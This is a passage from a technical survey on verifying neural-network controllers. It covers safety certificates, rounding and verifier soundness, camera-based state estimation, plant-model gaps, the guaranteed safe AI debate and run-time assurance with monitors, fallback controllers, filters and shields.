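Here $k_a$ is the rate at which the body absorbs the drug, $k_e$ is the rate at which the body eliminates it, and $V$ is the volume through which the drug spreads. The contribution peaks at $t = \ln(k_a/k_e)/(k_a-k_e)$. The rule is that the current concentration plus the peak from the next dose must not exceed the ceiling.

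With illustrative values of $k_a = 1$ per hour, $k_e = 0.1$ per hour and $V = 50$ litres, the peak comes after about 2.6 hours, and each milligram adds at most 0.0155 mg/L. If the ceiling is 40 mg/L and the patient's concentration is 30 mg/L, the largest permitted dose is about 645 mg. The rule is cautious because it ignores the elimination of the drug already in the blood, so in this model the concentration after that dose would peak at about 35 mg/L.

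The proof that the rule works forever is by induction over doses. By the time of each new dose, all earlier doses have passed their peaks, so their combined contribution can only fall. The new dose adds at most its own peak, and the rule keeps the sum below the ceiling until the next decision, when the same argument applies again. Sirman and colleagues checked this reasoning in the theorem prover Rocq. For fixed patient values, the rule is linear in the concentration and the dose, so the network verifier Marabou could check that their network, which has hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, obeys it. The Rocq proof includes Marabou's answer as an unchecked axiom, so a bug in Marabou could invalidate the result.

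The theorem depends on several assumptions about the patient and the treatment:

- The body is a single well-mixed compartment. More accurate models of vancomycin use several.
- The absorption rate, elimination rate and volume are known and do not change. Under the values above, a patient with no vancomycin in the blood may receive up to 2,583 mg. If the true volume is 35 litres instead of 50, that dose peaks at 57 mg/L.
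- The controller receives the exact concentration before every dose.
- Doses are at least as far apart as the time to peak. The study uses 12 hours.
- The patient swallows the drug. For infections in the bloodstream, hospitals normally give vancomycin intravenously, because the gut absorbs very little of it.

The formal statement also omits any drug already in the blood at the start, because its running total counts only the doses given during treatment. In the example, 12 hours after the 645 mg dose, the true concentration is about 13.4 mg/L, but the formal total is 4.3. A controller that received the lower figure could give 2,304 mg and push the true concentration to about 46 mg/L. A controller that received an accurate measurement would avoid this mistake, and the same induction should cover that case, but the theorem Rocq checked is slightly different.

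The proof also does not show that the treatment works. A network that always gave doses near zero would satisfy the rule while the infection went untreated. Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well their network doses patients, because they built it to demonstrate the method.

### How large a system, and how large a region

Contraction is a third kind of certificate, suited to following a planned path. Instead of showing that the plant approaches one fixed state, it shows that any two nearby trajectories approach each other, as measured by a distance that can vary from place to place. A drone that starts slightly off its planned path then converges on it. Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, train the controller and the distance measure together, each as a network with two hidden layers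 of 32 units. Their result is one of the larger ones in recent work:

| System | State variables | What was proved | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 4 | Return to a small set around the target | 21 hours to verify | Li and colleagues, 2025 |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | One set is invariant | 58 hours to verify | Li and colleagues, 2025 |
| Quadrotor | 10 | Contraction within a region | 11 minutes, with training | Harapanahalli and colleagues |
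| Quadrotor, fuller model | 12 | Nothing; over a million sampled runs converged | – | Li and colleagues, 2025 |
| Motorway traffic | 1,000 | No section exceeds its limit | 9 minutes, with training | Alavi and colleagues |
| Coupled oscillators | 13,659 | No angle exceeds its limit | 13 minutes, with training | Alavi and colleagues |

The last two rows rely on the system being monotone, which means that raising any state variable or input never lowers any variable at the next step. For example, more cars on a road now never lead to fewer later. If states are unsafe because some quantity is too high, the certificate can be monotone too, and checking a whole cell of the state space requires checking only its lowest and highest corners. Alavi and colleagues used this method to certify the oscillators with 13,666 simulator queries. Many plants are not monotone. One can embed any system in a larger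 monotone one, but Alavi and colleagues have not shown that their results carry over at this scale.

Without such a property, the computation needed rises steeply with the number of variables. Li and colleagues (2025) verified plants with two state variables in under four seconds each. For the six-variable quadrotor, they proved only that the plant can't leave one set, which requires checking just a thin layer at the set's edge.

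The size of the certified region matters as much as the number of variables. For the cart-pole, an earlier method certified a region with a volume of 0.021. A four-dimensional cube of that volume lets each variable deviate by only 0.19 in either direction, and an ordinary bump could push the plant out of it. Li and colleagues raised the volume to about 306, which corresponds to a deviation of about 2.1. Both the controller and the certificate improved, so the earlier controller may have worked outside its small certified region. A certified region is only a lower limit on the set of states from which a controller works. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) describes a controller that holds an iron ball in the air with a magnet and works from a larger set of states than its proof covers. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural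 Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) gives a method that can sometimes enlarge the certified region without retraining.

A large region can also come with a weak guarantee. Harapanahalli and colleagues' region extends 10 m in each direction from its centre and allows tilts of up to 22.5 degrees (0.39 radians). But they did not prove it invariant, and in simulation some trajectories left it before returning. The guarantee of convergence requires a margin around the planned path that lies entirely inside the region. In the simplest version they give, the drone must start within about 14% of that margin. For a drone hovering level at the centre, the tilt limit sets the margin at 0.39, so the drone's starting state must be within 0.056 of the plan. That allows a position error of less than 6 cm, even if speed, tilt and thrust match the plan exactly. A more precise calculation might allow a larger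 error, but it is hard to carry out. The proof also assumes that the motors can deliver any command, and the researchers leave limits on the commands to future work.

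## What a proof leaves out: sensors, arithmetic, software and the plant model

The proofs so far concern mathematical models. In most of them, the network calculates with exact numbers, the sensors report the true state and the plant follows its equations. A real machine departs from all of these assumptions, sometimes by a lot. Engineers have to find and close each gap separately, usually by proving a slightly stronger result or by taking measurements during operation.

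### Rounding

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after almost every operation, so the order of a sum can change its result. In an example from *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025), 64-bit arithmetic worked from left to right gives 0 for $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ but 1 for $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$. A graphics processor adds many numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary between runs, so the same network can give slightly different outputs for the same input.

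In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues built networks that exploited rounding inside a mixed-integer solver, causing a verifier that was complete in theory to "prove" false properties. Jia and Rinard, in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), found efficient ways to produce inputs that show two verifiers to be unsound. The standard remedy is outward rounding, which rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up. This works well for bound propagation, but tools that use a solver for part of the verification can still fail. When Szász and colleagues repeated Zombori's test on eight verifiers, three missed the problem.

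Outward rounding guarantees that the range a verifier computes contains the network's exact output. But the controller's output is rounded, and Szász and colleagues proved that it can fall outside that range if the verifier adds the numbers in a different order from the controller. They demonstrated the problem with sabotaged networks, one of which classified 98.11% of its test images correctly at one numerical precision and 0.11% at another. None of the eight verifiers they tested detected every sabotaged network.

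An ordinary network has no hidden mechanism that magnifies rounding errors, so this result should worry people who train their own networks less than people who buy one from a supplier they don't trust. The remedy is a verifier that follows the computer's order of operations and precision. It is sound if the computer always performs the same operations in the same order, which a simple industrial controller that runs one instruction at a time can do much more easily than a graphics processor.

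A proof can also include a margin for error. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) extends the VerSAILLE method to do this, and shows that some control rules allow no margin. Its example is a robot that can only move towards a wall. If the robot is $p$ metres away and updates its speed $v$ every $T$ seconds, the rule $Tv \le p$ provably keeps it from hitting the wall when the numbers are exact. But once the robot has reached the wall, any positive error in $v$ causes a collision. Stopping earlier doesn't help, because further small errors can use up the remaining distance. The rule becomes safe only if the robot can also reverse.

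The cruise control rule from the original VerSAILLE work had a similar flaw. It permitted states in which only braking at exactly the maximum rate would avoid a crash, and no real computer or brake is that exact. Teuber and colleagues revised the rule and proved that the network obeys it despite bounded errors in the commanded acceleration, which raised the verification time from 2 minutes to 9. They also re-verified, with a small error bound, the two vertical collision avoidance networks that had passed the original analysis. Networks that choose between fixed options are harder to verify with such errors, because even a tiny error near the boundary between two options can change the choice. The proof has to show that both options are safe wherever this can happen.

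If a proof allows some error, a tool can generate faster code that stays within the limit. For the robot, 32-bit code had a worst-case error of about 0.000005, but the proof allowed 0.25. The tool could therefore use numbers of at most 17 bits, which cut the running time from 68 clock cycles to 30. The collision avoidance networks needed 42 bits if every number had the same length.

Rounding also makes some counterexamples doubtful. Earlier verification competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the stated conditions by a small tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample for the same property could both count as correct. Ladner and colleagues describe a stricter rule for 2026. The input must lie exactly within the stated limits, and the organisers run the network themselves in a fixed version of the software. If the output breaks the requirement, the counterexample overrides any proof.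 If the output comes within 0.0001 of breaking it, the tool still gets its points, but other tools' proofs also count. The reference software rounds too, so the verdict can still depend on it. An engineer whose requirement depends on the fourth decimal place should add a margin.

### Bugs in the verifier

Verifiers are large programs and also have ordinary bugs. In the 2023 competition, the Marabou team reported proofs for every property in a group about image transformers. No tool produced a counterexample to contradict the claim, but the organisers later found that the proofs were unsound because of problems with an external solver.

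Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) recount this case in *SoundnessBench* and offer a way to catch such errors. They trained 26 small networks to give wrong answers on certain inputs chosen in advance, and to resist attacks on all the surrounding inputs. They then discarded every planted counterexample that strong attacks could find, which left 206. In two of the networks, the counterexamples were on average less than 0.001 from the nearest input with a correct answer, for inputs drawn from between −1 and 1. Any verifier that claims to prove a property violated by one of the 206 counterexamples must have a bug.

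Three well-known tools did so. On one network, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each "proved" all nine false properties. Both use a library called auto_LiRPA, which had a bug in its handling of average pooling, an operation that replaces each patch of an image with its mean. The library computed bounds as if the patches always sat exactly side by side. When they didn't, the bounds were wrong and it reported no error. The two tools would have seemed to confirm each other's results even though they shared this flaw. The library's developers fixed the bug after receiving the test cases. The 2023 version of Marabou also failed. Its developers suspect that its connection to the solver Gurobi is at fault, but nobody has found the exact cause.

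No verifier made a false claim about the fully connected ReLU networks, the type most often used as controllers. This is reassuring, although planted counterexamples reveal only the bugs that the test networks trigger. The competition organisers adopted the benchmark, which *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists among that year's queries. Another group of queries, SAT ReLU, consists of logic problems translated into ReLU networks, so an ordinary logic solver can supply the right answers independently.

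A stronger remedy is to have the verifier produce a proof certificate that a much simpler program can check, so that the verifier itself need not be trusted. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) explains that verifying a mature network verifier directly would be close to infeasible, because it is a complex library that runs on several platforms. The certificate is needed only when the result is that no counterexample exists, since a counterexample is easy to check directly.

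The network $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ from the earlier section shows what a certificate contains. Call the two ReLU outputs $a$ and $b$, and suppose that some $x$ between −1 and 1 violates the requirement $y < 1.1$. The upper lines for the two ReLUs and the supposed violation give three inequalities:

$$a - \tfrac12 x \le \tfrac12, \qquad b + \tfrac12 x \le \tfrac12, \qquad -a - b \le -1.1.$$

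Adding the three inequalities cancels every variable and leaves $0 \le -0.1$, which is false, so no violation exists. The certificate is the list of multipliers for the inequalities, here 1, 1 and 1. Finding multipliers can take a long search, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition. The Farkas lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution.

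When a verifier splits the problem into cases, its certificate is a tree that copies the verifier's search, with one list of multipliers at the end of each branch (*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, 2025). *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes storing the multipliers as exact fractions, so that the check involves no rounding. Marabou can already produce certificates, and researchers have written a checker for them and proved the checker correct.

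Few other tools produce certificates. The fastest verifiers mostly rely on bound propagation and don't produce them. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) reports that tools with certificates can't yet handle methods that first simplify the network, and proposes adding a second proof that the simplified network covers every behaviour of the original. A certificate protects against errors in the verifier, but it doesn't cover rounding in the controller because the proof is about the network computed in exact arithmetic.

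### From the network to running code

Engineers have to convert the trained network into a program that runs on the machine's computer. A mistake in this conversion could swap two inputs, scale a temperature wrongly or truncate the weights, and a proof about the original network would not rule out any of these errors.

CERN's cooling tower study reduced this risk by analysing the network as PLC code. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues proved, among other properties, that the mode scores can't overflow. Overflow happens when a result is too large for its storage space and wraps around to a wrong value. The exact numbers in a mathematical network can't overflow, so a network verifier would not have checked for it.

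General-purpose model checkers, programs that explore every state a piece of software can reach, can analyse such code. Fink and colleagues say the main benefits of these tools are that they are easy to use and accept a wide range of requirements. But they work only for small networks, and even for the cooling tower's network, most of the formal tools were slower than testing every input. Engineers can verify a larger network with a specialised tool and then bound the difference between the network and its code, as Teuber and colleagues did. The compiler and the processor still have to work correctly.

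Proofs about ordinary code may become much easier to produce. In *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the plan of a British research programme on AI and mathematical proof, Nora Ammann points out that formally verified software such as the seL4 operating system kernel has withstood sustained attacks by security testers on real systems, including a helicopter. Such proofs have been hard to extend to larger programs because they take so much effort, but Ammann expects AI tools to change that.

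If software proofs took less work, monitors would benefit more than neural networks. A simple monitor for the car in the previous section only has one rule, to brake if the gap is less than $v^2/(2B)$ plus a margin. A proof that the code follows this rule establishes what the monitor does. The program that runs a neural network is also short, consisting mostly of loops that multiply and add. A proof can usefully show that it never crashes and that it calculates the network's formula correctly. But the network's behaviour depends on its weights, which the program reads as data, so even a perfect proof of the program wouldn't show whether the network brakes in time.

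### When the sensor is a camera

Most of the proofs above assume that the controller receives the true state. When a controller works from images, estimating that state is the hardest part of the job, and these proofs leave it out. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024), a study for NASA, examines a typical case. An unmanned aircraft with a camera on its right wing taxis along a runway. A neural network uses each image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres and its heading error in degrees. A simple conventional controller steers using these estimates.

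Engineers can try to verify the network against a model of the images, as Sydney Katz and colleagues did for aircraft taxiing in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021). They trained a second network, a generator, to draw a plausible camera image from the aircraft's position, its heading and a few extra inputs that account for other differences between images. Joining the generator to the controller makes one network that takes a handful of numbers as input instead of pixels, and existing tools can verify it together with the aircraft's equations. They proved that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway and guides it towards the centre.

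This proof covers every image that the generator can produce, but it excludes wet tarmac or a long shadow across the centreline if the generator never produces them. Katz, Corso and colleagues therefore also used samples to measure how much of the range of plausible images their generator captured, so the overall guarantee is partly statistical even though the proof is exact.

The alternative is to bound the error in the estimate and leave the images out of the proof. Suppose, as a simplification, that the aircraft's distance from the centreline is $y$, the estimate is wrong by $e$, and each second the controller removes a fifth of the distance it sees:

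$$y_{t+1} = y_t - 0.2\,(y_t + e_t) = 0.8\,y_t - 0.2\,e_t.$$

If the error never exceeds 2 m, an aircraft 10 m off the centreline is at most 8.4 m off a second later, and it eventually settles to within about 2 m. Steady feedback can keep an aircraft on course despite some error in the estimates, which helps to explain what He and Schumann found when they compared two networks in a flight simulator. One network was slightly biased on one side of the centreline and the other was substantially wrong far out on the opposite side, but both kept the aircraft on course well enough. Long runs of large errors are more dangerous. In the simplified model, one estimate that is wrong by 20 m moves a centred aircraft by 4 m, and three in a row move it by almost 10 m.

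The bound on the error has to come from data, and conformal prediction is a popular way to get one. Engineers collect $n$ images for which they know the true position, calculate the size of the estimation error for each, and sort these errors from smallest to largest. For an accepted failure rate $\alpha$, the bound $q$ is the $k$-th smallest error, and

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil, \qquad P\big(|\hat y - y| \le q\big) \ge 1 - \alpha,$$

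where $\hat y$ is the estimate for a new image and $y$ the true value. With 999 images and a failure rate of 1%, $q$ is the 990th smallest error. The reasoning is short. If the new image comes from the same source as the others, its error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000, so it lands among the lowest 990 at least 99% of the time. The method needs no knowledge of how the network works, so it suits networks of any size. Kaulen and colleagues list it as an option in the verifier NNV for networks that are too large for a proof.

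The argument depends on exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new images together would not change their joint probability. Images collected on dry afternoons are not exchangeable with images from a rainy morning, so the guarantee doesn't apply in the rain. The guarantee is also an average over all images. If 5% of the images come from dusk, and the bound fails for a fifth of those but never by day, the overall failure rate is 1%. For an aircraft taxiing at dusk, the bound would still fail on 20% of images.

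Under any probabilistic guarantee, failures also add up over time. At ten images a second, a three-minute run down the runway produces 1,800 images, so a 1% failure rate allows an average of 18 bad estimates per run, possibly in a row. Engineers can instead get a guarantee for the whole run by treating each run as a single data point and recording its largest error. A 99% guarantee then needs at least 99 recorded runs, and the bound is the largest error among them. He and Schumann's simulator ran in real time, at about three minutes per run, so 99 runs would take about five hours. Guaranteeing a failure rate of one in a million runs would take more than five and a half years of continuous simulation, and the result would still apply only to conditions like the simulated ones.

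Out-of-distribution detectors are meant to flag changed conditions. They score each image by how much it differs from the training images, for example by comparing the network's internal signals with those for familiar images, and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Conformal prediction can set this threshold so that familiar images rarely cause false alarms. It can't limit the number of missed alarms, because that would require a representative sample of unfamiliar images, and nobody has one. Even a low false-alarm rate is a nuisance in control, since a rate of 1% at ten images a second means a false alarm every ten seconds on average. Requiring several alarms in a row makes false alarms rarer but delays the response.

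An unusual image also doesn't necessarily produce a wrong estimate. The network may work well under a strange sky but badly on a familiar-looking runway seen from an unfamiliar angle. He and Schumann found a gap of the second kind in the training data by plotting the camera positions, which is much simpler than using any detector. All the recorded runs began at the end of the runway, so the data didn't cover an aircraft that enters halfway along. Comparing the estimate with satellite navigation tests it directly, so that is usually the better check.

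### A plant that changes

Plant models can also be inaccurate or incomplete. In the car-following example, the rule assumes braking at 5 m/s² and requires a car closing at 10 m/s to brake when the gap is 11 m. Even if the network obeys this rule, worn brakes that deliver only 4 m/s² increase the stopping distance to 12.5 m, and the car hits the one in front at a relative speed of about 3.5 m/s. If the brakes also take 0.2 seconds to respond, a delay the model left out, the impact speed rises to 5.3 m/s.

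Engineers can account for brake wear by proving the requirement for a range of braking rates. Using 4 m/s² in the rule makes the car safe for any braking rate of at least 4 m/s², but the car has to keep a larger gap even when its brakes are new. A delay before the brakes act needs a different model, with an extra state variable or a margin for the distance the car covers during the delay.

Comparing the plant's behaviour with the model's predictions during operation can reveal that the model is no longer accurate, but only for behaviour that occurs. A car that always brakes gently provides no evidence about its maximum braking rate, so worn brakes may first show up in an emergency. Scheduled tests at full force provide that evidence, and the safety argument should state how often they are run and how much wear could occur between them.

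A proof applies to one particular set of weights, so it also stops covering the controller after retraining. Even a small update to improve fuel use requires a new proof. That is easy to accommodate if verification takes nine minutes, as for Teuber and colleagues' cruise controller, but a serious obstacle if it takes 58 hours, as for the six-variable quadrotor in the previous section. The operator should store a digital fingerprint of the verified weights and set the controller to start only if its weights match. A controller that keeps learning while it operates changes faster than anyone can repeat most of these proofs, so bounding its commands is more practical.

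### Guaranteed safe AI

The gap between model and machine is also central to a debate about much more ambitious guarantees. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that powerful AI systems should come with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Closed-loop verification has the same structure, with the plant model as the world model. The proposal extends it to systems that act in society.

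Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs give certainty about symbols, not about the physical world. In Dickson's view, the most serious threats from AI involve things like human biology, and nobody has a model of these precise enough to support a proof. Even a perfect model would need measurements of the starting conditions more detailed than anyone can make. Dickson also doubted that advances in AI would remove these obstacles soon enough to matter.

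Supporters of the approach reply that the model doesn't have to be complete. Ammann, for example, sets out plans for models that represent their own uncertainty, including uncertainty that can't be given a probability, and for guarantees that put an upper limit on the probability of harm. A monitor would check during operation whether observations still fit the model. Ammann also accepts part of the criticism, saying that as proofs become easier to produce, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, so people need better tools for examining them.

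This reply works for unknown quantities but less well for unknown mechanisms. A range for the braking rate covers worn brakes, but it doesn't cover a burst brake line unless someone thought to model one. If engineers keep making the model more conservative to cover such surprises, they eventually can't prove any action safe. Dickson's objections have little force for a cooling tower, because it has a few well-understood variables and engineers can measure most of them. They are much stronger for a car among pedestrians, and stronger still for a general-purpose AI system advising a government.

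The largest test of the idea has moved away from physical control for now. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 under David Dalrymple to show that AI could control physical systems under mathematical guarantees. In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part that would have developed specialised AI. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary frontier models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. The programme moved £18 million from the cancelled part to its tools for modelling and proof.

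ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, reports that the agency then dropped a planned second round of funding for applications to physical systems, although the first-round projects will run to completion. Ammann, who has succeeded Dalrymple as director, writes that international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers" now looks less likely to come in time, so the programme concentrates on making society more resilient. The programme has a budget of £59 million and is due to end in late 2027. Eight projects share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove the security of widely used software and hardware. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* advertised a further call worth £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, with proposals due by 31 October 2026.

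ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks, and doesn't present it as a concession to critics. But the critics' objection is also weakest for software, because a program's environment is a processor that follows a published specification almost exactly. Ammann still intends to return to physical systems as the tools improve. For automated control, the plan is to certify a main controller, a run-time monitor and a backup controller together as one system.

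## Adding a monitor and a fallback controller

Run-time assurance limits what a learned controller can do, without proving anything about the controller itself. A trusted monitor watches the plant and switches to a simpler, trusted fallback controller before the learned one can cause harm. The safety argument doesn't rely on the network, so it still holds after the network is retrained.

A monitor and a fallback controller cost money and can fail. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) therefore advises against adding them when a simple controller could do the whole job, or when engineers can check the main controller exhaustively.

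### The Simplex design

The standard way to add a monitor and a fallback controller is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues proposed in 1994 for trying out new control software on safety-critical systems. The standards body ASTM has since published a practice for run-time assurance. In a Simplex system, the learned controller normally runs the plant. The fallback controller may be slower or less efficient, but engineers have analysed it thoroughly. The monitor reads the plant's state at regular intervals and applies a switching rule, which specifies the states in which the learned controller may keep running the plant.

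The rule has to keep the plant in a recoverable state, meaning one from which the fallback can keep it safe from then on. Requiring only that the plant is safe now isn't enough, because a car that has hit nothing may already be going too fast to stop in time. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) calls confusing "safe" with "recoverable" a common error in applied work.

Suppose a plant's deviation from its target grows by 20% at every step, harm begins at a deviation of 1, and the fallback can remove at most 0.1 per step. At 0.6 the plant is still safe, but the fallback can no longer keep it safe, because the deviation rises to 0.72, the fallback reduces it only to 0.62, and it keeps growing. The fallback can prevent harm only if it takes over at a deviation of 0.5 or less, so a monitor that waits for 0.9 acts too late.

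If the plant starts in a recoverable state, and the monitor always switches to the fallback before the plant stops being recoverable, the plant is guaranteed to stay safe whatever the learned controller does. While the learned controller is in charge, the plant is in a recoverable state, and no recoverable state is unsafe. After the switch, the fallback keeps the plant safe, because that is what "recoverable" means. *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance* (Slagel, White and colleagues, 2024) presents this argument in a formal language for systems that mix software and physics, so that engineers can reuse the general proof for a particular machine.

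Engineers must still show that the machine meets the assumptions. The monitor must receive the true state, the switch must work, and the fallback must perform as its model predicts. The monitor must also check often enough, and the fallback must complete its recovery within a set time. Nigam and Talcott (2023) automated proofs of these two timing requirements in *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures*.

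### A switching rule for braking

Suppose a car is driving at speed $v$ towards a stationary obstacle, and the fallback controller brakes at a rate $b$. The learned controller could do anything, so the monitor's check must allow for the worst case, full acceleration $a$. Let $t$ be the time from one check until the brakes act if the next check fails. If the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds and the brakes take another 0.1 seconds to respond, $t$ is 0.2 seconds.

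As in the control envelope for car following, the gap must cover the distance the car travels before the brakes act, $vt + at^2/2$, plus the distance it then needs to stop from a speed of $v + at$. The learned controller may therefore stay in charge only while the gap is larger than

$$d_{\text{need}} = vt + \tfrac12 at^2 + \frac{(v+at)^2}{2b}.$$

At 20 m/s, with $a = 2$ m/s² and $b = 6$ m/s², this is $4 + 0.04 + 34.68$, or about 38.7 m. A car that passes a check can accelerate fully until the next check takes effect and still have room to stop, so it can brake in time if that next check fails.

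The guarantee holds only if the numbers used in the proof are accurate. On a wet road the brakes might deliver only 3 m/s², which raises the distance needed to stop to about 73.4 m. A monitor that still uses 38.7 m would trigger the fallback far too late, and the guarantee would no longer hold because the brakes are weaker than the proof assumed. The table shows the worst case for a car at 20 m/s.

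| Gap at which the monitor's last check passes | Real braking | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 38.7 m | 6 m/s² | Stops just in time |
| 33.3 m (rule ignores the delay) | 6 m/s² | Hits the obstacle at 8 m/s |
| 38.7 m | 3 m/s² | Hits the obstacle at 14 m/s |
| 73.4 m | 3 m/s² | Stops just in time |

The monitor also needs a margin for sensor errors. If the speed reading can be 0.5 m/s too low and the distance reading 1 m too high, the monitor should act at a measured gap of 41.5 m.

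### Finding the recoverable states

Few plants have a formula as simple as the car's. One option is to compute a set of recoverable states in advance. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, did this for a pole that a motor-driven arm balances upright. The learned controller is a network with 128 hidden neurons, and the fallback is a conventional linear controller. The state $x$ consists of two angles and two angular velocities. They found a matrix $P$ such that the fallback can recover from any state with

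$$x^\top P x < 1.$$

The left side is an instability index that ranges from 0 when the pole is perfectly balanced to 1 at the edge of the region, where the monitor switches to the fallback. Computing it takes less than half a microsecond, so the monitor can check it every 2 milliseconds. When someone pushed the pendulum hard, the learned controller began to lose control of it, and the fallback recovered it. Nesti and colleagues also simulated the fallback from states on the edge of the region, varying the model's parameters by 5%, and found no failures. They accept that such sampling can't give an absolute guarantee.

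The other option is to simulate the fallback during operation. At each step, the monitor predicts where the learned controller's command would take the plant, then simulates the fallback from there. It accepts the command if the simulated plant stays safe and ends in a small set of states that engineers have already proved safe, such as standing still. Hobbs and colleagues point out that this copes better with complicated plants and changing surroundings, because engineers don't have to compute a large set of safe states in advance. But a long simulation is more sensitive to noise and modelling errors than a short one.

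Either method must allow for disturbances, as a Lyapunov function's certified set must. For a robot that must return to a planned path, *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) requires that, at the edge of the recoverable region, the fallback pull the robot back at least as fast as disturbances can push it out.

If neither method is practical, engineers can train a network to estimate which commands are recoverable, but the guarantee is weaker. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* describes a monitor that adjusts its switching threshold based on its past errors. This limits the long-run rate of errors in the monitor's uncertainty estimates, but any single error could still cause a crash.

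### Filtering commands with a barrier function

A switch is abrupt, since the learned controller has full control one moment and none the next. A filter instead changes each command as little as safety allows. It needs a barrier function $h$ that engineers have already proved valid. If the plant follows $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u$ and the learned controller wants the command $u_{\text{des}}$, the filter solves

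$$\min_{u \in U} \|u - u_{\text{des}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(x)^\top\big(f(x) + g(x)u\big) + \alpha h(x) \ge 0,$$

where $U$ is the set of commands that the actuators can deliver. The constraint is the usual barrier condition, now applied to each command. Far from the edge of the safe set it rarely matters, and the command passes through unchanged.

For the car, $h = d - v^2/(2b)$, where $d$ is the gap. The gap shrinks at the rate $v$, and the command $u$ is the acceleration, so the constraint becomes

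$$u \;\le\; b\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1\right).$$

The value of $\alpha$ determines how early the filter intervenes. The table gives the limits at 20 m/s for a car with $b = 6$ m/s² and a maximum acceleration of 2 m/s².

| Gap | $\alpha = 1$ per second | $\alpha = 5$ per second |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | No effect | No effect |
| 50 m | Brake at 1 m/s² or harder | No effect |
| 40 m | Brake at 4 m/s² or harder | No effect |
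| 36 m | Brake at 5.2 m/s² or harder | Brake at 2 m/s² or harder |
| 33.3 m | Brake at 6 m/s² | Brake at 6 m/s² |

A small $\alpha$ gives passengers a smoother ride but makes the filter interfere earlier. These figures assume that the filter acts continuously and without delay, so a real filter needs an extra margin like the one in the switching rule.

Filters work well when an outsider supplies the main controller. Hobbs and colleagues describe the Robotarium, a laboratory where people anywhere can submit code to run on a group of small robots. A filter prevents collisions while changing each user's commands as little as possible, so the staff don't have to verify the code.

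The optimisation can fail when constraints conflict and no command satisfies them all. Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping a backup controller for such cases. Coordinating commands across spacecraft also helps. In *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, van Wijk and Hobbs (2023) simulated several spacecraft inspecting another. A central filter that chose commands for all the inspecting spacecraft satisfied every constraint in all the random scenarios. When each spacecraft filtered only its own commands, some scenarios included violations.

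### Shielding during learning

Trial and error on a real machine can be expensive, and penalizing errors in the training score doesn't prevent them. A shield blocks each unsafe command during training and substitutes a safe one, so the controller can explore without breaking anything. Engineers can keep the shield in place after training.

Shields are most practical when the controller chooses from a short list of actions. A program can then use a finite model of the plant to work out which actions are safe in each state. *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* (2024) did this for a satellite that switches between operating modes, using a model learned from data. Computing the shield took under five minutes. In 1,000 simulated runs of ten orbits, every satellite with the shield survived, while every satellite without it failed, usually by running out of power.

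That is a strong result for the simulator, though at 95% confidence it is compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.3%. In about 60% of the model's states, the shield could guarantee that the satellite would stay functional. In 20%, no action gave that guarantee, so operators would have to keep the satellite out of those states.

*Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (2019) explains that, for many safety-critical systems, no shield can always return control within a few steps, because nobody can guarantee that a limited number of corrections will be enough.

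### Checking a recovery plan at every step

Simplex needs a fallback that engineers have verified, but for complicated plants the best available fallback may itself be a neural network or an optimiser. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove this requirement by checking individual plans instead of the controller that produces them. At each step:

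1. The learned controller proposes one command.
2. An unverified planner extends this command into a recovery plan, a sequence of commands that should end in a state that is safe forever.
3. A trusted checker simulates the whole plan.
4. If the plan is safe, the checker stores it and issues its first command. If the plan is unsafe or the check takes too long, the checker issues the next command from the plan it stored earlier.

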